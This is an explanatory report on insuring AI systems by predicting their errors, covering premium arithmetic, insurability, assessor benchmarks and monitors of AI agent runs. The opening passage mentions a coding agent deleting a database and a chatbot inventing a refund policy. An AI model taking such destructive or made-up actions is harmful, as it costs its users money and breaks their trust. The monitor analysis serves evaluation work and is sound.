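# Error-prediction models as a basis for AI insurance and liability

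## What would it mean to insure an AI system on a prediction of its errors?

AI insurance covers losses caused by an AI system's mistakes, such as a chatbot misquoting a refund rule or a coding agent deleting a database. An insurer has to set the premium before those mistakes happen. For cars and houses, it can base the premium on decades of claims. AI systems have a short loss history, and Cohen and Mithal noted in *AI in insurance and insuring AI* (2024) that it may go out of date quickly because the technology keeps changing.

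An error predictor might substitute for the missing history. It is a separate model that estimates the probability that an AI system will fail on a given input or task. An insurer might set a premium from such estimates. A seller might promise its customers a level of performance and use the predictor to check the promise. A judge might want to know whether anyone could have foreseen a particular failure.

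### What an error predictor is

Researchers usually call an error predictor an "assessor". To build one, someone collects past inputs, notes which AI system handled each of them, and grades the results. Each row of the training data holds an input, a description of the system (its size, for instance) and a grade. A model fitted to these rows can take a new input and return a probability of success before the system has answered. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) uses this timing to distinguish an assessor from a verifier, which checks an answer once it exists.

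*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for error predictors, defines an assessor as a function *a* that takes the features *x* of an input and estimates P(*v* = 1 | *x*), where *v* is 1 if the system's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The predicted chance of an error is therefore 1 − *a*(*x*).

A predictor is black-box if it needs only the inputs, outputs and past results of the insured system, meaning the AI product whose failures someone wants to predict, warrant or insure. It does not need the system's code or its internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer. Some black-box predictors do not need the outputs either. *PredictaBoard* bars entrants from using a model's answers, partly so that a persuasive wrong answer cannot mislead the predictor. It allows them to use activations, but its baseline predictors do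 not. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does use outputs. Its external evaluator looks at a security filter's decisions and estimates whether each was correct, although nobody has graded the decisions and no human is allowed to inspect the inputs. An insurer whose client handles private customer messages could easily be in the same position.

The assessor that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe is technically independent. It is a standalone system that can work without running the system it judges, and outside auditors can develop it. Insurance needs a stricter, financial independence, because the maker of a product gains from a low estimate of its errors. For insurance, an independent predictor is one that the maker of the insured system neither built nor pays for.

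*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes predicting a system's failures from explaining them or proving that they won't happen. Prediction means estimating the probability that the system will work in a given situation, so a mediocre system can still be highly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. They judge the first safer because its operator knows when a human has to step in. An insurer could also limit coverage to daytime driving.

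### From errors to a premium

A premium is the amount a policyholder pays for a promise of compensation if certain events occur. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a training text for actuaries, stresses that insurance is an unusual product because the insurer, unlike a seller of canned soup, does not know the product's cost at the time of sale. The insurer has to estimate that cost, usually starting by multiplying frequency (claims per unit of activity) by severity (the average cost of a claim).

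Take an illustrative case, with invented figures. A company runs a support assistant that answers 1,000,000 customer queries a year. It errs on 2% of them. One error in 200 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $400. That makes 20,000 errors and 100 claims a year, and the expected loss is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1/200 × $400 = $40,000,

or four cents a query.

An insurer would charge more than the $40,000 it expects to pay in claims, because it must also cover staff, brokers' commissions and taxes, and it puts capital at risk in case the year goes badly. The textbook chapter *Premium Foundations* (Frees, Garrido and Sahasrabuddhe) lists several rules for charging for that risk. One sets the price before expenses at the expected loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation, which is the typical distance between a year's actual losses and the average. If claims arrive independently,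 average 100 a year and cost exactly $400 each, the yearly count will typically differ from 100 by about 10, so the standard deviation is about $4,000. Suppose the insurer adds one standard deviation, has $10,000 of fixed expenses, and pays a tenth of the premium in commission and tax. The premium is then ($40,000 + $4,000 + $10,000) ÷ 0.9 = $60,000.

The $4,000 covers bad luck but not the possibility that the insurer has the wrong error rate. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), a rate should include a charge for random variation and a further charge for any systematic gap between estimated and expected costs. For AI systems, the systematic gap is likely to be the bigger worry. If the assistant actually errs on 3% of queries, the expected loss is $60,000, and claims alone use up the whole premium. The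 $20,000 shortfall is five times the ordinary year-to-year variation and recurs every year until someone notices.

A good error predictor would narrow that gap, but it supplies only one of the four numbers in the calculation, the 2% error rate. The number of queries comes from usage logs. The share of errors that become claims depends on whether customers notice the mistake, lose money because of it and complain. A record of right and wrong answers doesn't show any of these things. The $400 has to come from claims files.

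In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) similarly use performance tests in their pricing formula, in place of claim-frequency tables that do not yet exist. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so the proposal comes from an interested party.) They estimate severity from incident records, the cost of comparable mistakes made without AI, and adversarial testing of how badly a system can fail. They add that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs. A performance test counts failures, not claims, so an insurer also needs evidence of how often failures lead to claims. If one error in 100 led to a claim instead of one in 200, perhaps because a consumer group had published a template complaint letter, the expected loss would double to $80,000 even though the error rate had not changed.

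### Who pays whom, and when

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, whether or not anyone has bought insurance. Trout and colleagues recount that when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline was liable and had to honour the discount. Insurance transfers such a cost, or the policyholder's own loss, to a company in exchange for a premium paid in advance. A performance warranty is a promise to pay if a system falls below a stated level of performance, whether or not anyone sues. Cohen and Mithal found both warranties and liability policies for AI already on the market in 2024.

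| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives the money | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | The party responsible in law | The person harmed | After a judgment or settlement |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, for the policyholder | The person harmed | After a claim that the policy covers |
| First-party insurance | The insurer | The policyholder | After a covered loss to its own business |
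| Performance warranty | The seller, or an insurer behind the seller | The buyer of the system | When measured performance falls below the stated level |

An event can trigger one type of cover but not another. If the support assistant gives one customer a wrong answer that costs her $400, the company may owe her the money and its liability insurer may pay. A warranty against error rates above 3% would pay nothing, because one mistake in a million queries barely changes the rate. If the rate rises to 5% but no customer complains, the warranty pays even though the liability insurer receives no claim.

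### What makes a risk insurable

Some risks are beyond insurance at any sensible price. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense a classic list, which they trace to Berliner's work of 1982, into six conditions. In plain words:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how likely they are and how large.
3. One policyholder's losses are independent of another's.
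4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. The premium is acceptable to both sides.
6. The policyholder does not cause losses on purpose, or take less care because someone else pays (moral hazard).

The support assistant meets several of these conditions. Its errors are unplanned, and a cap on payouts can limit the total loss. An error predictor helps most directly with estimating likelihood. It might also reduce moral hazard, if the predicted error rate and then the premium rise when a policyholder lets quality slip.

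It helps little with the condition that losses be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an assistant like the one above, and expected losses are $40 million. If the losses are independent, the total typically differs from that figure by only about $126,000, or 0.3%, compared with 10% for a single policy. But suppose all 1,000 assistants run on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other firms build their products, and an update to it raises every error rate from 2% to 3%. Losses then rise by $20 million, and selling more policies of the same kind only adds to them. Such a shared failure is plausible because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only new insurability problem that AI brings.

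Cohen and Mithal assessed several possible AI policies against a similar list of seven conditions. They saw no difficulty with chance, but rated independence, predictability and fairness (in which they included moral hazard and the tendency of bad risks to buy the most cover) as "problematic but manageable". These are two authors' judgements about a market with hardly any past claims, and they rely heavily on the analogy with early cyber insurance.

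### Three jobs, three kinds of accuracy

To set a price, an insurer needs a predictor that gets the total expected loss right. This depends on calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the queries given a 10% chance of error, about 10% should be answered incorrectly. If the support assistant's overall error rate is 2%, a predictor that returned 2% for every query would not distinguish risky queries from safe ones, but it would still give the correct expected loss for the year, as long as the mix of queries and the cost of errors held steady. Overestimates and underestimates on individual queries largely cancel out, whereas a consistent bias in one direction makes the total wrong, which is why *CorrectGuard* treats calibration as especially important for monitoring a whole population of decisions.

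If the seller of the assistant warrants an error rate below 3%, it pays nothing at a true rate of 2.9% and the full payout at 3.1%. A bias of 0.2 percentage points in the estimated rate, which would matter little to an underwriter, can therefore decide whether the warranty pays. Grading a random sample of 1,000 queries by hand would not settle the question, because at a true error rate of 2% the estimate has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, too large to distinguish 2.9% from 3.1%. A predictor could cover all million queries, but its bias would have to be smaller than the margin in dispute, and buyer and seller would have to agree beforehand to accept its estimate. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, deals with the problem by contract. Cohen and Mithal report that it ties the evaluation to specific tasks and agrees on the metrics and thresholds with the client.

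A court case would usually concern one failure and one victim. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, liability for damage by AI arises when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. Harm counts as foreseeable if "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it, even if the system's designers did not. This is a research paper's reading of the law, not a statute or a ruling, and a real court might ask for less than every conceivable method. But if foreseeability is the issue, the yearly rate of 2% is nearly useless as evidence. A lawyer for the customer who lost $400 would want to show that questions like hers were recognizably riskier than the million others, which requires a predictor that can separate risky queries from safe ones. The company would also need to have been able to consult that predictor on the day the assistant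 answered her.

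## How does a model predict another model's errors, and how accurately?

Training an error predictor on graded answers takes four steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues followed them in 2025 to build the baseline predictors for PredictaBoard.

1. **Collect graded answers.** They took the question-by-question results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, an exam of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
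2. **Turn each question into numbers.** The crudest method counts the words in it. An embedding, a list of numbers computed by another model, places questions with similar meanings close together. They tried four representations, from word counts to an OpenAI embedding.
3. **Fit a classifier.** Logistic regression, the simplest kind they used, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success: *a*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*·*x*)). Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the grades as closely as possible.
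4. **Test it on unseen questions.** They held back part of MMLU-Pro for this. For a harder test they used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 questions from which the classifiers had learned nothing.

Each classifier predicted the errors of a single language model. Four representations, three types of classifier and 41 models made 492 pairs of model and predictor.

An insurer of the support assistant could do the same with past customer queries. Grading would probably cost the most, because a year of refund questions, unlike an exam, doesn't come with an answer key.

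### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the prediction and what happened:

BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*(*xᵢ*) − *vᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *vᵢ* is the grade, 1 or 0, on question *i*. If the predictor gives a 90% chance of success, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. A perfect predictor scores 0.

The score is hard to interpret when failures are rare. For the support assistant, a predictor that gave every query a 98% chance of success would score 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196, close to a perfect 0. But its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

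AUROC has the opposite problem, because it depends only on how the predictions are ranked. Halving every predicted failure rate would leave the AUROC unchanged but halve the premium. Researchers therefore report calibration separately, often as the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group predictions of similar size, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed failure rate in each group, and average the gaps.

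An accuracy-rejection curve plots a system's accuracy on the questions it answers against the share it refuses, when it refuses the questions with the highest predicted risk of error first. The curve starts at the system's accuracy on all questions and, if the predictor is any good, rises as the system refuses more. Someone who can tolerate a 10% error rate on the answered questions can read off the largest share that the system may accept.

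The table gives that share for the best pair at each tolerance in the experiments by Pacchiardi and colleagues. The best language model they tested, a version of GPT-4o, answered about 75% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so the second column shows what a perfect predictor could achieve with a system of that accuracy.

| Errors tolerated | Perfect predictor, system 75% accurate | Best pair on MMLU-Pro | Best pair on BIG-Bench Hard |
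|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 83% | 22% | 4% |
| 5% | 79% | 5% | 0% |

The 20% tolerance was easy to meet because it required removing only a small share of GPT-4o's errors. At a 10% tolerance, the best pair accepted about a quarter of what a perfect predictor would accept. Most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best was near 0.7.

Even these figures are somewhat generous, because each is the best of several hundred pairs, picked after the results were in. An insurer would have to choose its predictor and cut-off beforehand. But the drop between the last two columns exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar questions. The dataset had no BIG-Bench Hard results for GPT-4o, so the strongest systems are missing from the last column.

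These results cover simple classifiers and old language models. PredictaBoard's website shows no later scores, so evidence of progress has to come from other tests.

### Reading the answer as well as the question

The PredictaBoard baselines received only the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much additional input helps a predictor. They trained language models to estimate whether another model's answer was correct, given the question alone, the question with the chosen answer, or the question with the full written response.

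A predictor given only the question can learn which kinds of question a system tends to get wrong. If it is also given the chosen answer, it can draw on its own knowledge of the subject. The full response adds clues in the phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". Accuracy rose with each addition. The chosen answer added four percentage points for predictors trained on one system and seven for a predictor trained on several.

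A model's own estimate of whether it is right usually predicts its errors less accurately than an outside predictor does. Xiao and colleagues tested the probability that Llama3-70B assigned to its own answers being right and found an AUROC of 0.584. An outside predictor about a ninth of the model's size reached 0.849. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, a newer model trained to reason step by step, whose estimates had an AUROC of 0.861 against the outside predictor's 0.877.

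*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a small outside predictor that reads answers, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.65 for the models' stated confidence. On 397 test questions that some models answered correctly and others incorrectly, the predictor still tended to rank the correct answers higher, so it was doing more than recognizing hard questions.

For the support assistant, the choice depends on when someone needs the prediction. A predictor that reads only the question can send a risky query to a human before the assistant replies. One that reads answers has to wait for the reply, but it can hold back a doubtful answer before the customer sees it. It can also estimate how many answers in last year's logs were wrong.

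An insurer might also ask the maker for access to the system's internals. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict a model's success in mathematics and coding from its internal activations before it wrote anything. But such access may not help much. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier read a model's hidden states 48 tokens (word fragments) into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. At least one predictor that read only the visible text did as well or better. The comparison is rough because only 45 of the 412 answers tested were wrong.

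*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) predicts a model's errors from the surprisal of the question's text. A token's surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so an unexpected word scores high. The paper tests this on five datasets of idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech. On the hardest of these, simpler measures such as average log probability often caught no errors from the larger models. A fuller set of surprisal measures caught some, with the clearest gains on small models. The method doesn't need the model's answer or activations, but it needs token probabilities, which a provider may not disclose.

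### One predictor for many systems

Training a new predictor for every product would take thousands of graded answers each time. Xiao and colleagues instead trained one predictor on pooled graded answers from eight language models, with close to 10,000 answers from each. They compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The pooled predictor did better on all eight models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC.

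The predictor also worked on models it had not been trained on. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors performed equally well. This suggests that an insurer with records from many clients could make useful predictions about a new product's errors as soon as it arrives.

The pooled predictor transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models. When trained on MMLU, an exam similar to MMLU-Pro, and tested on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Xiao and colleagues reduced the error to 0.031 by adjusting the MMLU-trained predictor's probabilities using 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers.

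A calibration error of 0.031 is good by research standards but poor for the support assistant, because it allows the estimated overall error rate to be off by as much as 3.1 percentage points, more than the assistant's entire 2% error rate. The actual bias could be much smaller, since overestimates and underestimates cancel, and calibration might be better for a system that rarely fails. But an insurer with 700 randomly chosen, graded answers from the client's own traffic could count the mistakes instead. If the true error rate is 2%, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points and no systematic bias, provided the grading is correct.

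An insurer can estimate a model's overall error rate by checking a plain sample of its answers. A predictor is more useful when the mix of queries changes, or when the insurer wants to charge more for some kinds of query than for others.

### What the models have in common

A predictor trained on some models works on others partly because the same questions are hard for different models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, then compared the models in pairs. If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, it should tend to do better than another model on the questions where it is more confident.

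It hardly ever did. They measured the link with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one. The average was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even that small link disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. An easier mathematics benchmark was the exception, at 0.072, but there the reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they could.

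At least on factual questions, the models' confidence did reflect how hard a question was for the models as a group. On the general-knowledge questions, shared confidence and shared performance had a correlation of 0.59. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. On olympiad mathematics, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The models gave a single yes or no per question, so a finer scale might have detected more.

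This is mostly good news for an outside insurer, which loses little by not relying on a system's self-assessment. In six of seven comparisons, the average confidence of all the models predicted one model's success better than that model's own repeated self-assessments did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found the same pattern for behaviour more generally. Given a model's measured history, an outside model predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions. Neither correlation is high, but the useful information was in the model's record, which an insurer can also hold.

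But a predictor that has learned only which questions are hard for models in general will make nearly the same forecast for every product. An insurer couldn't use it to decide which of two competing assistants deserves the lower premium, though a company could still use it to flag a refund question as hard. Xiao and colleagues' work offers a hint of this problem. When they hid the name of the model being judged from one version of their predictor, its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. That version could see each model's chosen answer, which may have made the name less necessary.

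A predictor can learn a system's particular weaknesses from that system's graded answers, if there are enough of them. Because some queries are hard for many models, different models may fail on the same queries, which could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

### Rating tasks on ability scales

A classifier can use embeddings to detect that two questions are similar, but embeddings don't show what makes either question hard. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) instead used ratings that a person can read. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, and each step up means that roughly a tenth as many people could answer the question. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and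 its ratings agreed well with those of five of the paper's authors.

Models are scored on the same scales. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain account of the method, a model's ability score is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning. It correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems typically rated about 2 on that scale, and 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems rated around 4 and 5. An underwriter could use a profile of such scores to identify work that a product should not be doing.

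To predict errors, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 language models. Each classifier used the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess.

| Test questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

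A fine-tuned language model that read the raw question text did about as well on familiar tasks but fell further on unfamiliar ones.

Some of the difference between the newer study's 0.84 and PredictaBoard's 0.7 probably comes from the questions rather than a year's progress. Failures are easier to rank in a collection that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones. In the newer study, even a predictor built on an older type of embedding reached 0.74 on tasks it had not trained on.

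Microsoft also reports that the method predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. For comparison, someone who always predicted success for OpenAI's o1 would have been right 84.3% of the time, because o1 answered that share of the questions correctly.

With an AUROC of 0.84, the company could catch about 10,600 of the support assistant's 20,000 errors by flagging the riskiest tenth of its million queries. This illustration assumes that the risk scores of failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width. About 10.6% of the flagged queries would be errors, compared with about 1% of the remaining 900,000. That gap is wide enough for an insurer to price the two groups differently or exclude the riskier one. The flags would be less useful to a lawyer, because nearly nine in ten flagged queries would still get a correct answer. With an AUROC of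 0.75, the figure for unfamiliar benchmarks, the company would catch only about 7,200 errors.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what a system can do to what it tends to do. An insurer would want to know both, since losses can come from a system's tendencies, such as taking needless risks, as well as from a lack of skill.

### Short answers and open-ended work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that can be marked right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, because automatic graders could not mark them reliably. Xiao and colleagues allowed free-form responses, but their grader was given the correct answers. They also tested database queries written from plain-English requests, where the pooled predictor reached AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.929. The results therefore extend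 beyond exams and trivia to some practical work that a computer can check.

Within that scope, it is fairly well established that an outside predictor can rank a system's answers by risk much better than chance, and usually better than the system can. It is less certain how well a good result on one task generalizes to others. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely even between prediction tasks defined on the same dataset. A support assistant may be reliable about delivery dates but unreliable about refunds for the same orders.

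Open-ended work is hard to grade, and grading is the first step in training a predictor. Two competent people may disagree about whether a contract summary is good enough, and a summary can be mostly right with one expensive omission. A predictor trained on such grades learns to forecast the grader's opinion. *RPRA* (2026) tested something similar by asking models to predict the verdict of an AI judge that applied written criteria. Most models beat chance on most datasets, even when the criteria were deliberately reversed, though they did worse than with the ordinary criteria. But the test material included standard benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, and none of these studies tested whether a predictor could identify the contract summaries that will later cost a client money. Longer jobs, in which an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them, need separate evidence.

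## Can the failures of AI agents be predicted before or during a task?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It takes an action, such as querying a database or running a command, then reads the result and chooses its next action. The support assistant would become an agent if it could look up an order, check the refund rules and send the customer money. Researchers call one attempt at a task a run, and a run can take more than a hundred steps.

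Failures are harder to predict for agents than for models that answer a single question. A small early error can spoil every later step, or the agent may correct it. Many tasks can be done in several ways, so an unusual action isn't necessarily wrong. Tools can time out or return unexpected results. The same agent may also fail at a task it completed on an earlier attempt.

### The same task, different results

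Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how often an agent's results differ between attempts at the same task. They tested six coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with automated tests to check each repair. Every agent attempted every task ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time.

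Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words did not make the results repeatable, because the hardware and software that run a model also introduce small variations. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different solutions. Results also varied in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, where one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on a later attempt.

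*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how consistent an agent's results are across repeated attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistent failure counts as consistency because it is predictable, and an insurer can exclude a task that the agent always fails.

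Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in four groups. The other three groups cover robustness to faults and reworded instructions, how well an agent's confidence matches its results, and how severe its violations are. Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over that period. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

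The agents also rated their own confidence after each task, and these ratings were noticeably better calibrated in recent models. In customer service, recent models' ratings also distinguished successes from failures better. On the general tasks they did not, and some of the newest models' ratings distinguished them less well than those of older models. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which would worry an insurer of the support assistant, though 26 tasks are a small sample.

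### Hard tasks and failing runs

Task-level prediction estimates how often a system fails on a kind of task, before any particular attempt. Run-level prediction estimates whether an attempt in progress will fail. Studies of agents usually mix the two by pooling runs from many tasks and computing a single AUROC.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two faults in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor with no information about the individual runs could assign a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and 90% to every run of the second.

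The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 failure-success pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the reverse is true and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half correct. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90, although the AUROC within each task is 0.5.

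The general formula is

A_pooled = *w* × A_within + (1 − *w*) × A_cross,

where *w* is the share of pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task. With two tasks, *w* is 0.18. In the large collections of repeated attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, it was below 0.0007, so a predictor's skill at spotting a failing run had almost no effect on its pooled score.

In the largest collection, of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the results of the same agent's other attempts at a task had an AUROC of 0.945 when runs from all tasks were pooled. When it compared runs of the same task, its AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than chance. Published monitors, which follow a run and estimate whether it will fail, often report pooled scores between 0.85 and 0.94. Such a score is therefore no evidence that a monitor can tell a failing run from a successful run of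 the same task.

### Before the first step

When nobody has attempted a task before, a predictor has to estimate its difficulty from a description. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)).

Here *θ* is the agent's ability, estimated from its past results, and *β* is the task's difficulty, estimated from features of the task. When the two are equal, the agent has an even chance of success. On SWE-bench Verified tasks not used in training, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.841, close to what some monitors achieve after following the run.

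However, the features included the reference solution and the tests used for grading, which a customer with an unsolved problem doesn't have. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.718 from ignoring the task and using each agent's average success rate. On two benchmarks absent from the training data, the best results were 0.696 and 0.743.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested a wider range of tasks across 17 benchmarks, including web navigation, cybersecurity and function calling (using software tools through structured commands). Assigning every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents are better than others. They therefore checked whether their predictor correctly ranked the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings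 was 0.399 on familiar benchmarks and 0.225 on new ones.

For unfamiliar work, a few trial runs probably predict failure better than a description of the task does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined one collection of runs that covered 17 models and ten domains, with about three attempts per model and task. The failure rate in the other attempts predicted a run's result with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Another agent's record can also help. Two models' success rates on the same 500 coding tasks correlated at 0.863.

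### While the agent is working

The same study compared several predictors within tasks, using only information available at the time of the prediction. Early in a run, nearly all scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Results of other attempts at the task | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, a released monitor, before the first step | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
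| Automata, a published monitor, after one turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Classifier using the run so far, after five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |

(The researchers had to rebuild Automata from its description, but their version matched its published pooled score on complete runs.)

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple classifiers could predict failure from a model's internal activations in the first round of a task. Access to the agent's internals hardly helped when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried similar classifiers on two other models. The average AUROC within a task was about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They suspect that such early signals mostly reflect how hard the task is.

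Predictions improved as runs went on for weaker agents. For three Llama-3 models, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, where 0.5 is chance. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at chance through twenty turns. Across the 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than strength, so this is only an association, but if it holds, an insurer's predictions could get worse as clients upgrade to stronger agents.

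Failures on long research tasks are also hard to predict early. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models search the web for answers to hard questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and tries another. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The confidence an agent states halfway through therefore often refers to an idea it is about to abandon. The AUROC scores pool different tasks, so the true signal for an individual run may be even weaker.

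An agent can also be trained to predict its own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the eventual result. On simulated household chores, the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the reward. Calibration also improved greatly, though partly because the model learned how rarely it succeeds.

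Hathidara then separated the two kinds of prediction and found that the agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but had not detectably improved at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In text-based games, this second ability did improve, by 0.07 over the first three steps, so training may be able to produce some of it.

### Pricing many runs, preventing one loss

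An insurer can price coverage for an agent's runs, such as the support assistant's queries, without knowing which ones will fail. Suppose it covers 1,000 repairs like the first Django task and 1,000 like the second, and expects 100 failures from the first group and 900 from the second. If runs fail independently, the total number of failures will typically differ from 1,000 by only about 13, so the insurer can estimate the cost of covering all 2,000 repairs.

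The collection of 17 models offers some direct support. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.103 both when they used only the results of other attempts and when they added the full record of the run being predicted. Adding the record improved the ranking of runs a little, but on this measure it did not improve the probabilities, which premiums depend on.

Failure rates have to be accurate, and the repeated runs needed to measure them are expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a difference of two percentage points in success rate on 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36. Enforcing a tight performance warranty on an agent could therefore require a lot of spending on testing.

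Preventing a particular loss requires stopping or checking the right run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs to find out when early stopping helps. With a fixed computation budget, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, before stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved. On a second collection of runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at the smaller budgets.

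That threshold is for saving computation. An insurer cares about the cost of the failure, which may be far higher than the cost of the computation, so a weaker monitor might look worthwhile. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 similar refunds and gets 200 wrong. Each mistake costs $1,000, and a human check that would catch it costs $5. If the company checks the tenth that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 rates riskiest, it catches about 27 mistakes, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The checks cost $5,000 and prevent about $27,000 in losses.

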